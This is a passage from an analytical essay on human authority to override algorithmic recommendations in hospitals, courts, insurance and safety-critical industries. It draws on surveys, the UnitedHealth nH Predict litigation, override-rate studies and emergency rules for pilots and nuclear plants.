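### From surveys to courtrooms

Real verdicts would be better evidence than mock ones, but few are available. Most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and those that reach trial can take years, as Penn State notes. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Mock verdicts are still somewhat relevant to settlements because, as Tobia and colleagues note, each side bargains with a jury's likely decision in mind.

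Aviation has a longer legal history. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and according to Elish, courts have consistently upheld this, although software now does much of the flying. Dinerstein says courts have held people liable both for using autopilot and for not using it, but names no cases. If that is right, pilots are closer to Ozer's judge than to Bernstein's radiologist, since neither choice protects them.

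The mock jurors also did much less than real jurors do. They read a short description online and answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses argue over whether the AI's advice should have been followed or having to persuade other jurors. In every experiment in which a professional rejected a machine's advice, the advice was right and someone came to harm, so participants never judged an override that turned out well. Such an override would never reach a court either.

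These cases make overriding look riskier than it is because harm is certain in them. An operator's risk of losing a lawsuit depends on how likely harm is and how jurors would react to it. Suppose a doctor thinks that following a recommendation carries a 10 percent chance of serious harm and overriding it a 5 percent chance, and that jurors would react as they did to the brain bleed. If every harmed patient sued, the doctor would lose 5 percent of the time after following (half of 10 percent) and about 3.6 percent of the time after overriding (72.9 percent of 5 percent). Under these assumptions, the doctor has a legal reason to comply only if overriding would cut the chance of harm by less than about a third.

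Nurses like Beebe may have more to fear from managers and licensing boards than from jurors. The German physicians are the closest match to those managers and board members. They were more lenient than the public overall, but they were rating a fellow doctor rather than a nurse who had departed from a protocol.

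## Workplace rules that discourage overrides, and how often people override

A nurse who rejects an automated alert has to answer to her supervisor long before any case could reach a jury. Hospital policy may give her formal authority to reject the alert, but her practical authority also depends on whether she can reach a physician in time, how many other patients are waiting and what happened to the last nurse who rejected one. An employer can therefore take away her practical authority without changing the policy.

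Formal authority to override software can even count against a worker. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told the US Senate on behalf of National Nurses United that vendors and hospitals treat clinicians' right to override software as a reason to hold them liable for any harm, while limiting what they can learn about the software. The union has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people blamed a car owner more when the car had a manual mode.

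Some workplace rules add a burden to every override, right or wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, having to make a phone call or write down a reason raises the fixed cost of overriding, $d$. The prospect of discipline after a mistaken override raises the blame penalty, $D_{II}$.

### What nurses say they are allowed to do

In a survey reported in June 2023, National Nurses United asked 1,042 registered nurses about AI that affected patient care and staffing. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24 percent said it had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the software, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about 16 percent of all nurses surveyed said the software had prompted such choices and that they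 could not override it on their own.

The union was asking Congress for a legal right to override, so it gained from showing that nurses lacked one. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against AI in its members' workplaces, though it accepts that AI could help nurses. Becker's Hospital Review doesn't explain how the union found its respondents. Nurses who are angry about AI may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to how common the problem is among American nurses.

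The question was also broad. A nurse who cannot override a staffing program may have had no say over staffing before it was introduced. The answers also reflect what nurses believe the rules are. Beebe would presumably have said that she needed permission, while her hospital says the blood draw was optional. Nurses' beliefs matter more than the policy for predicting what they will do, but a hospital that wants to fix the problem needs to know whether to rewrite the rule or explain it.

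National Nurses United ran a larger survey in early 2024, with more than 2,300 responses. It reported that 40 percent of nurses at hospitals that score patients' risks, likely outcomes or readiness for discharge could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices assess pain or wounds from images and sound, 29 percent could not change the result. A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to override it by treating the patient as she thinks best, but the score then stays in the record next to her contrary decision.

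### When an alert becomes an order

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give intravenous fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, had to disobey his charge nurse to override the software. The alert only flagged possible sepsis, but the protocol called for a room, vital signs and fluids, and the charge nurse told him to follow it. The message became firmer at each step, although nobody had learned anything more about the patient.

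Hart had worked at the hospital for several years, which may have made it easier to refuse. Even so, Scientific American reports that his objection came across as defiance, although nobody was acting in bad faith. If the physician had not overheard the argument, Hart would have had to keep refusing a direct instruction or give fluids that he believed were dangerous.

This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. Even if that describes the policy accurately, it may have been of little use to Hart, because the charge nurse was enforcing a protocol and neither of them mentioned an exception in it for dialysis patients.

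Hospitals can attach a weaker instruction to an alert. Staff at Elven Mitchell's hospital must check the patient after every alert, which takes time, but they can still choose the treatment.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston uses an early-warning program called Concern. When the program rates a patient as at risk, the nurse is supposed to investigate. Nurses were hesitant at first, and hospital leaders assured them that the program was there to support their judgement. A team at Columbia University built it from nurses' own behaviour, including how often they check on a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off". An alert therefore partly reflects the nurse's own worry, and she would be counting her suspicion twice if she treated it as independent confirmation. But having a score may make it easier for her to persuade a physician to come to the bedside.

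### Permission, written reasons and time

Having to ask permission looks like a plain loss of authority, but it can help a nurse who is afraid of blame. In the earlier sepsis example, where a needless treatment costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, a blame penalty of 10 lowers the nurse's threshold for treating from 10 to 5 percent. Now suppose she must phone a physician before declining to treat. The call is a nuisance that costs her 0.2, but a physician who agrees with her takes over the blame. Her threshold becomes

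$$\frac{c_I - d}{c_I + c_{II} + D_{II}} = \frac{1 - 0.2}{1 + 9 + 0} = 8\%$$

This is closer to 10 percent than the threshold she would have used alone. The benefit disappears if the burden of the call on her exceeds 0.5, which could easily happen if the physician is slow to answer or tends to complain. A nurse with no fear of blame would do slightly worse under the rule, because the call would lower her threshold from 10 to 8 percent.

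The calculation assumes that the physician is willing to approve the override. A physician who expects to be blamed for a missed case has the same reason as the nurse to comply with the alert. If the physician complies, the nurse receives an order to treat, which is harder to refuse than the alert.

Similarly, writing a reason takes effort but gives the operator something to show a reviewer. How much this requirement discourages overrides probably depends on who reads the reason and how much the operator has to write, which could be as little as two words for Kentucky's judges.

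Time pressure can keep people from overriding a recommendation even when no rule discourages it. General practitioners interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* described having ten minutes for a patient who might have dozens of recorded problems. Of the 20 British clinicians in the study, 16 said an experienced clinician must oversee any decision an AI advised, and 16 said a tool would not be used unless it was simple and fit into their existing records system. These demands conflict when a doctor disagrees with the tool, because accepting a suggested drug takes seconds, while rejecting it responsibly may mean going back through the patient's history.

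Software can also add to the time pressure. Half the nurses in the union's 2024 survey said their employers used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69 percent said the estimates did not match their own. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, said the software routinely rates patients as less ill than they are, which leaves units short of nurses. A nurse on such a unit would have less time to check the next alert.

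In some systems, overriding is the easy option. A family doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* described constant warnings that "I just quickly click through to get them out of my face." The doctor could dismiss a warning with one click instead of stopping to think about it, and so had plenty of practical authority but used it without much judgement.

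The social consequences of overriding a system are harder to see in a policy document. Before UC Davis introduced its chest sensors, Beebe and her colleagues wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to the alerts. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers, and that she felt they saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. A nurse who gets that reputation for asking about a device has reason to hesitate before ignoring its alerts.

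### Override records and adherence targets

Employers have good reason to record who overrides what, because without those records nobody could find out whether an alert is useful. But using them to compare individuals can mislead managers, because equally careful operators can have very different override rates.

In the hypothetical hospital, 2,000 patients produce 270 alerts, of which 80 are true. A nurse who checks for the sign that points away from sepsis would find it in 8 of the true alerts and 95 of the false ones. She would be right to override those 103 alerts, or 38 percent. Suppose that on a cancer ward the sign appears in 80 percent of the false alerts, because cancer often disturbs the readings that trigger them. A nurse using the same rule there would override 160 of 270 alerts, or 59 percent, and a manager looking at override rates would think she had a compliance problem.

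An adherence target goes further by setting in advance how far operators may depart from the machine's recommendations. The best-known allegation that a company set such a target concerns the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits). The subsidiary's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient will need.

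*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, HEALTH CARE un-covered's follow-up to an investigation by the news site STAT, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

One percent would leave very little room for judgement. Suppose a care coordinator has 20 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 400 days in total. If the target applies to the total, she has 4 days to spare. If one patient needs an extra week, she is 3 days over and can only get back on target by shortening other patients' stays. If the target applies to each patient, she has less than five hours to spare per stay.

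A target like this turns a prediction into a recommendation. The software only estimates how long a patient will stay, but staff who must match the estimate are in effect told when to discharge the patient.

### UnitedHealth's reply and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and care teams plan ahead. It says that care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't determine whether care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth, which is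 part of UnitedHealth's Optum division. An Optum spokesperson has also said that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

As described, the formal rules make it easier to override the projection than to enforce it. A coordinator can approve more days alone but has to involve a physician to end coverage. The reported target would discourage coordinators from approving more days, because every long stay would count against them. The physicians' review is a safeguard, but it can't show whether coordinators felt free to approve longer stays.

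The two possible mistakes would also differ in visibility. A stay that runs over the projection affects the coordinator's figures straight away, while one that ends too early may come to light only if the patient appeals. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and that about 90 percent of the denials they appealed were overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the algorithm's error rate among all denials could be much lower than the 90 percent that people often quote.

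The lawsuit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of nH Predict.

The judge, John Tunheim, ruled that federal law barred several of the plaintiffs' claims but let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the case depends on whether the company did what those documents said.

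A later ruling bears more directly on whether staff could override the software. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company had argued against producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court disagreed because it considered any change in incentives or discipline after that date relevant. It did not require the company to hand over the source code or the data behind the software. The personnel records are more useful for judging staff's practical authority, because source code could show how nH Predict projected a stay but not what happened to a coordinator who ignored the projection.

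The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. naviHealth's staff and software arrived together, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible or whether staff were under pressure to follow the software.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to seek class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because on September 1 the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) directed both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines. It also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint, adding a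 defence unrelated to what coordinators were free to do. As the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains, the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance, and UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

### How many clinicians say they fear legal trouble

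The law is a vaguer threat to clinicians than a manager's target, and few studies have counted how many worry about it. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of the 20 clinicians were concerned about the legal implications of not following an AI's recommendation. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. The interviewers also used open questions, so some of the other 17 may have shared the concern without mentioning it.

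Two of the 20 thought AI could help them legally, because it would document the reasons for a decision. That record would mainly help doctors who agree with the AI.

One general practitioner in the study, who helps to assess and regulate digital health tools, said the tool could make the decision if the technology company accepted liability for mistakes. If the doctor was liable, the GP wanted the tool only to predict the risk, as red, amber or green, and not to recommend what to do. This may not protect doctors much, since dismissing a red flag could look just as bad in court as rejecting a recommendation.

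*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on interviews with 42 American physicians, includes a family doctor's concern about being blamed for overriding an alarm. The doctor imagined a program that flags a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and concludes that there is no immediate danger, but the patient then dies by suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability. The paper doesn't report how many of the physicians worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI.

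Both studies asked about hypothetical tools, and 18 of the 20 British clinicians had little or no experience of AI in health care. They were predicting how they would feel, which may differ from how they would act.

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 senior British cardiologists about disagreements with AI. Over half already used AI tools in their work. If they had found coronary artery disease and the AI had not, they wanted to be, on average, 69 percent confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI. If the AI had found disease and they had not, the figure was 65 percent.

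These thresholds don't suggest much fear. A doctor who was afraid of dismissing a correct alarm should want to be far more than 65 percent sure that the patient was healthy, and should want more confidence to dismiss an alarm than to dismiss an all-clear. On average, the cardiologists wanted slightly less confidence to dismiss an alarm. Some mentioned legal liability, but as a risk of following the AI when it contradicted a diagnosis of disease, since they would remain responsible for the patient. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how many mentioned this either.

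The cardiologists said they would act more cautiously than their thresholds suggested. Their most common response to a disagreement was to order more tests, and many would ask a colleague. Only a few would do nothing further. Extra tests let a doctor put off deciding whether to follow or override the recommendation. This may be good medicine when the doctor is unsure, but a doctor worried about blame would do the same. A hospital that counted only overrides would miss these cases.

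### How often people override

Mahdavi and colleagues also analysed what cardiologists did in a clinical trial with 854 patients. The doctors read ultrasound scans of the heart under stress and received a report from the program EchoGo Pro, which rated the risk of severe coronary disease as high or low. The program rejected 26 percent of the scans because of poor image quality. The table covers the remaining scans, except seven on which the doctors reached no conclusion, and also includes the Kentucky bail decisions.

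| | Decisions against the machine | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Heart scans rated high risk | 49% (36 of 74) | 82% if the two readings were unrelated |
| Heart scans rated low risk | 14% (77 of 551) | 18% if the two readings were unrelated |
| Kentucky bail, money not recommended | about 50% | 69% before the recommendation existed |

The two rows on heart scans are a small test of whether effort and visibility explain override rates. Disagreeing with a high-risk report took the doctors no more effort than disagreeing with a low-risk one and left the same kind of record, yet they disagreed with high-risk reports more than three times as often. Much of the difference arises because the doctors found disease in only 18 percent of the patients. Even a doctor who ignored the reports would have contradicted far more of the high-risk ones than the low-risk ones.

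Some of these disagreements were not really overrides. The program was designed to detect severe narrowing of the arteries, while the doctors looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall, so both could be right about a patient with mild disease. The program's report also gave a risk rating and did not recommend an action.

Judges override often too. *Man and machine*, a review of AI in judging, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations overrode about 30 percent of them. The review also lists two other studies with high override rates.

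The Kentucky judges overrode more often than the judges in the trial, even though they had to give a reason each time, so requiring a two-word reason evidently did little to discourage them. A more likely explanation for their high override rate is that the legislature was recommending something they had mostly not been doing.

Visibility alone doesn't seem to stop people from overriding either. A judge's decision is on the record under the judge's name, so anyone can see an override. But judges don't usually work under a manager who sets targets for agreeing with the software, as naviHealth's coordinators reportedly did. Visibility probably matters most when the person who sees the override can also punish it, though this is a guess from a handful of very different jobs. To test it properly, an employer would have to vary the effort of overriding and the visibility of overrides separately,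 while keeping the same software and staff.

Overriding can also become more common with experience. In Virginia, where judges receive a risk assessment when sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations' influence declined over time. *Man and machine* takes this as reassurance that judges are not developing automation bias. But judges may also have been nervous about overriding at first and become less so when they faced no consequences, or they may have found the advice unhelpful.

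### Why a low override rate does not show fear

The table's comparison column shows that the override rate can be a poor measure of how much a tool changes decisions. Kentucky's judges rejected the recommendation about half the time, but it still raised the share of lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points. The judges in the randomised trial agreed with the tool much more often, yet it made no significant difference to how often they wrongly released or detained people. Many of them may have agreed with the tool because they would have made the same decision without it.

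The same goes for the cardiologists, who agreed with EchoGo Pro on 82 percent of the scans that both could read. Because most patients were healthy, two unrelated sets of readings with the same numbers of positives and negatives would have agreed on 74 percent. The remaining 8 points don't show that the doctors followed the program either, since both readings were based on the same scans. Running the program afterwards on scans from the trial's control group, whose doctors received no report, would show how often doctors agree with it when it can't influence them.

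Fear is even harder to detect than influence. Here are four versions of the hypothetical hospital, each with 270 sepsis alerts.

| | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Nurses check for the sign and expect no blame | 103 |
| Nurses check for the sign but expect a blame penalty of 10 | 0 |
| Nurses never check | 0 |
| The model already accounts for the sign, and nurses know it | 0 |

Nurses who never check the alerts show automation bias, and those who check but expect blame for overriding show defensive compliance. Where the model already accounts for the sign, nurses are right to follow every alert, because each flagged patient has about a 30 percent chance of sepsis. All of these hospitals record zero overrides, so an administrator could not tell from that figure alone why nurses follow the alerts.

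Asking the nurses for their private judgement before they act would help identify those who expect blame. Those nurses would say that 103 of the flagged patients don't need treatment, and would then treat them anyway. The other two groups would report no such conflict between their judgement and their actions. To separate those two groups, the hospital could show the nurses some test cases in which the alert was plainly wrong and see who noticed.

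Another method is to check whether people's decisions change when the consequences of overriding change. The personnel records in the UnitedHealth case might make this possible, because they cover the periods before and after nH Predict came into use. If coordinators began to face discipline for long stays and the lengths of stay then got closer to the projections, that would be much better evidence of pressure than any override rate.

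## Designing the authority to override

If nurses stopped fearing blame, they would override more alerts, but patients would benefit only if the extra overrides were good ones. Studies comparing overrides with the machine's advice in several jobs have found that some operators improve on the machine and many make things worse. The result seems to depend largely on whether they have information the machine lacks.

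### Do overrides improve decisions?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

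A lenient judge will see more released defendants misbehave than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the algorithm's. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

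The better and worse judges overrode about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police had rearrested somebody else for a serious violent offence. However, 10 percent of 62 judges is about six people, and *Man and machine* describes the sample as small.

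In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short personal profiles. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the two sources gave almost identical advice. When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting them override the advice by adjusting it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

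The students' adjustments lowered accuracy, though the loss after advice from the algorithm was not statistically significant. They were also less likely to correct a large error than a small one, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard. But someone who did surprisingly well or badly in the test may have looked ordinary in a short profile, leaving the students little chance of knowing which predictions were far off.

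Radiologists did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025). Seven of them looked for fractures in 336 X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. At least five of the seven disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. However, they had read the X-rays before seeing the AI's output, so these were not overrides. The result also depends on agreement among at least five specialists, which is more reliable than the judgment of one doctor on a night shift.

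A second round of readings, held at least eight weeks later, is a better test. The same radiologists read the same images with the AI's output available. Copying the AI every time would have classified 276 of the 336 images correctly, but the average radiologist got about 308 right, so their overrides must have fixed about 32 more errors than they introduced, on average. The radiologists also beat their first-round average of 284, so the AI helped them too, unless they had just improved with practice.

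Nearly all the benefit of overriding the AI came when radiologists kept their first reading. On average, each radiologist changed about 13 answers to disagree with the AI, and only 47 percent of those changes were right. Of the 37 answers changed to agree with it, 83 percent were right. This is another reason to have operators form their own judgement before they see the machine's, when there is time.

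The differences between these groups make sense given the information each had. The judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The radiologists specialised in children's X-rays, and the AI was right about this disease in only 75 percent of examinations, compared with about 90 percent in an earlier study of adults. Lee and colleagues also mention a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked.

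A hospital can't predict the effect of removing the blame penalty from its nurses' current overrides alone. A nurse who fears blame overrides only when she is nearly certain, so her few overrides tend to be right. Without the penalty, she would also act on weaker doubts, so a smaller share of her overrides would be right, even if her patients were better off overall.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

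Counting errors can give the wrong answer about whether overrides help. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Operators correct 80 of these but also spoil 90 recommendations that were right. Suppose also that an uncorrected machine error does five times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation. The overrides then raise the number of errors from 100 to 110 but reduce the total harm by more than half.

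| | Operators always follow | Operators may override |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 100 | 20 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 110 |
| Total cost | 500 | 190 |

Of the operators' 170 overrides, 90 were wrong and 80 were right, so they raised the number of errors, but they cut the total cost by more than 60 percent. Overriding lowers the total cost in this example as long as an uncorrected machine error costs more than 90/80, or about 1.13, times as much as wrongly overriding a correct recommendation. If it costs five times as much, an override is worth making whenever the chance that the machine is wrong is above one in six.

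The ratio of five might apply if the machine's errors were missed dangers and the operators' errors were unnecessary checks. If spoiling a correct recommendation instead did five times as much harm as a machine error, overriding would raise the total harm from 100 to 470. An audit therefore has to record the type of each error. Angelova and colleagues checked whether such differences could justify the bail judges' overrides by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and got similar results.

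A good total can hide a group of overrides that did more harm than good. Suppose that night-shift operators corrected 5 machine errors but also overrode 40 correct recommendations. Those overrides saved 25 and cost 40. If the night staff had followed the machine, the total cost would have been 175 rather than 190, with 75 errors. The employer would still need to find out why the night shift did so badly before taking away its authority to override, since the staff may have had nobody available to ask.

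### When nobody sees the other outcome

The hypothetical audit works only if someone knows which recommendations were right. Pauling and colleagues had two senior radiologists decide this for every image. A court can't determine this for a defendant it jails, because someone in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, and both would release the same 70. Of those 70, 10 misbehave. The judge also releases 10 people the algorithm would have detained, and 3 of them misbehave, for a total of 13. The algorithm would have released a different 10, but the judge detained them, so there is no record of how they would have behaved. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 10, if all of them would have behaved, to 20, if none would have. The judge may therefore have done worse than the algorithm or much better.

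When Angelova and colleagues analysed real data using just these two extreme assumptions, they could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues used the way the court assigned cases to estimate how many defendants with a given score would misbehave if a judge released all of them. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and each judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone is released, and repeated this for higher and higher scores. The method depends on the trend continuing that far, but several ways of drawing it gave similar results.

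Employers could use this method if their rota assigns cases roughly at random and includes enough people. It works better for groups than for individuals. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs, so the city could not use them to pick out its six or so good judges and restrict the rest.

An employer with fewer cases could have experts review a random sample of decisions without knowing what the machine recommended. The sample has to include decisions where the operator followed the machine. If reviewers look only at overrides, they will find the 90 correct recommendations that operators wrongly overrode in the invented audit but miss the 20 machine errors that nobody corrected.

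### Who may override, and how often

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. A bedside nurse often has more understanding than anyone else but less control, and a manager may have the reverse.

People with the authority to override also need guidance on when to use it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose repeatedly between two applicants. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others from an AI that ignored both. The researchers told them which kind they had, and that relying on the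 first could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override, and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They had been free to reject the advice, but had no rule to cite if a manager asked them to justify doing so.

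*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers explicitly that they may override, training them on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that the time overriding takes doesn't hurt their careers. This last step is hard to guarantee where managers measure speed.

Another way to restrict overrides is to limit their number. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) modelled a caseworker who assigns homeless families to housing. The default rule gives each place to the neediest family, and the caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to use for families who would benefit more. Using one now leaves fewer for later, so the best policy is to override only if the gain is larger than the value of saving the override.

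With two decisions left and one override, the value of saving the override is the average gain from using it on the last decision. For example, if an override has a one-half chance of gaining nothing and a one-quarter chance each of gaining 4 or 16, the average gain is 5. The caseworker should then save the override if today's gain would be 4 and use it if the gain would be 16. This policy gains an average of 7.75 over the two decisions, compared with 7.5 for taking the first gain available and 10 with no limit on overrides.

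Pokharel and colleagues prove that if every gain became ten times as large, the caseworker would override just as often, because the value of saving an override would also grow tenfold. How often the caseworker overrides depends instead on how unequal the gains are. If a few cases matter far more than the others, such as families in immediate danger, the caseworker does best to save overrides for them. In data from St. Louis, real caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when it had recent openings. They also overrode most on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

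A limit on overrides makes sense for housing because each one uses up a scarce place, but much less sense for sepsis alerts, where declining a blood draw uses up nothing. A nurse who had run out of overrides would have to draw blood even when she thought it unnecessary. A limit could still be useful if operators override carelessly, since it would push them to save their overrides for the cases they feel surest about. The model doesn't cover this because its caseworker always judges the gain correctly.

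### Overriding towards the safer action

In the earlier example of a plant with a possible leak, the operator should shut down if the chance of a leak is above 10 percent, so overriding an alarm to keep running requires being more than 90 percent sure that there is no leak. It is reasonable to let one person shut the plant down alone but to ask for a second opinion before anyone overrides an alarm, especially as waiting for approval to shut down is most dangerous when there really is a leak.

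The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* apply to US nuclear plants licensed under the newer Part 53. They allow a reactor to adjust its output to demand only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a human operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve the refusal. The same section does require a senior person's approval for departing from the licence in an emergency.

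Overriding towards caution works well only if the system has a safe state, in which it can stay without harming anyone while people work out what is wrong. A conveyor belt is usually safe once stopped, but an aircraft in flight has no similar state because it can't stop. At Three Mile Island the reactor had already shut down, but its fuel still produced heat and needed cooling. The operators who turned off the backup pumps thought they were taking the safer action, so a rule requiring the safer action would not have helped.

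Adam Hart's patient in Nevada had no clearly safe option either, since both waiting and giving fluids could have harmed her. She needed somebody who could think of a third treatment. When neither of the machine's options is clearly safer, the rule should bring in an expert quickly instead of favouring one option. It must also specify what happens if the expert doesn't reply in time, or staff will end up following the protocol by default.

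An override that looks cautious can protect some people and harm others. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court staff who prepared the risk reports could recommend overriding the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, and nearly always in favour of detention. Detention prevents new crimes while it lasts, but it also keeps innocent defendants in jail for weeks. If the court made it easier to override in favour of detention, it would probably jail more people.

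### Emergency rules for pilots and nuclear plants

Pilots, plant operators and offshore workers have formal emergency rules that specify who may act, when and with whose agreement. The same questions arise when workers override software, although these rules mostly cover departures from regulations or planned work.

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plant | Offshore oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The pilot in command | At least a licensed senior operator must approve | Anyone on the facility |
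| When | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | An emergency in which the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action that would provide it is apparent | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm |
| What they may do | Deviate from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires | Take reasonable action that departs from the licence | Stop the work or refuse a task |
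| What follows | A written report, if the aviation authority asks for one | The plant notifies the regulator | A written record of the decision to restart |

The rule for pilots is the broadest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. A nurse who needs a physician's permission to act, by contrast, may have the responsibility without the power. The pilot needs nobody's approval because no one on the ground could give it in time with the same knowledge of the situation.

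The rule for most nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x), dates from after Three Mile Island. Before it, the regulations did not let a plant depart from its licence under any circumstances. In *Staff Requirements*, Chilk (1982) circulated the proposal to change this as secretary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The document says that absolute compliance can get in the way of protecting the public and that plant owners are "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences, which is much the same problem as defensive compliance.

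In the proposal's example from the accident, operators needed to shut off tanks that hold emergency cooling water under nitrogen pressure, to keep the nitrogen out of the reactor core. The licence prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation. The commission also expected trouble when several pieces of equipment failed at once, emergency procedures contradicted each other, or routine tests fell due during an emergency.

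An earlier review had suggested that the most senior NRC staff available should agree to each departure. The commission rejected this, arguing that requiring agreement would shift the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and that NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge the action. The same objection applies to any approval rule. If a nurse has to call a physician who has never seen the patient, for example, the physician's approval may not add any knowledge to the decision.

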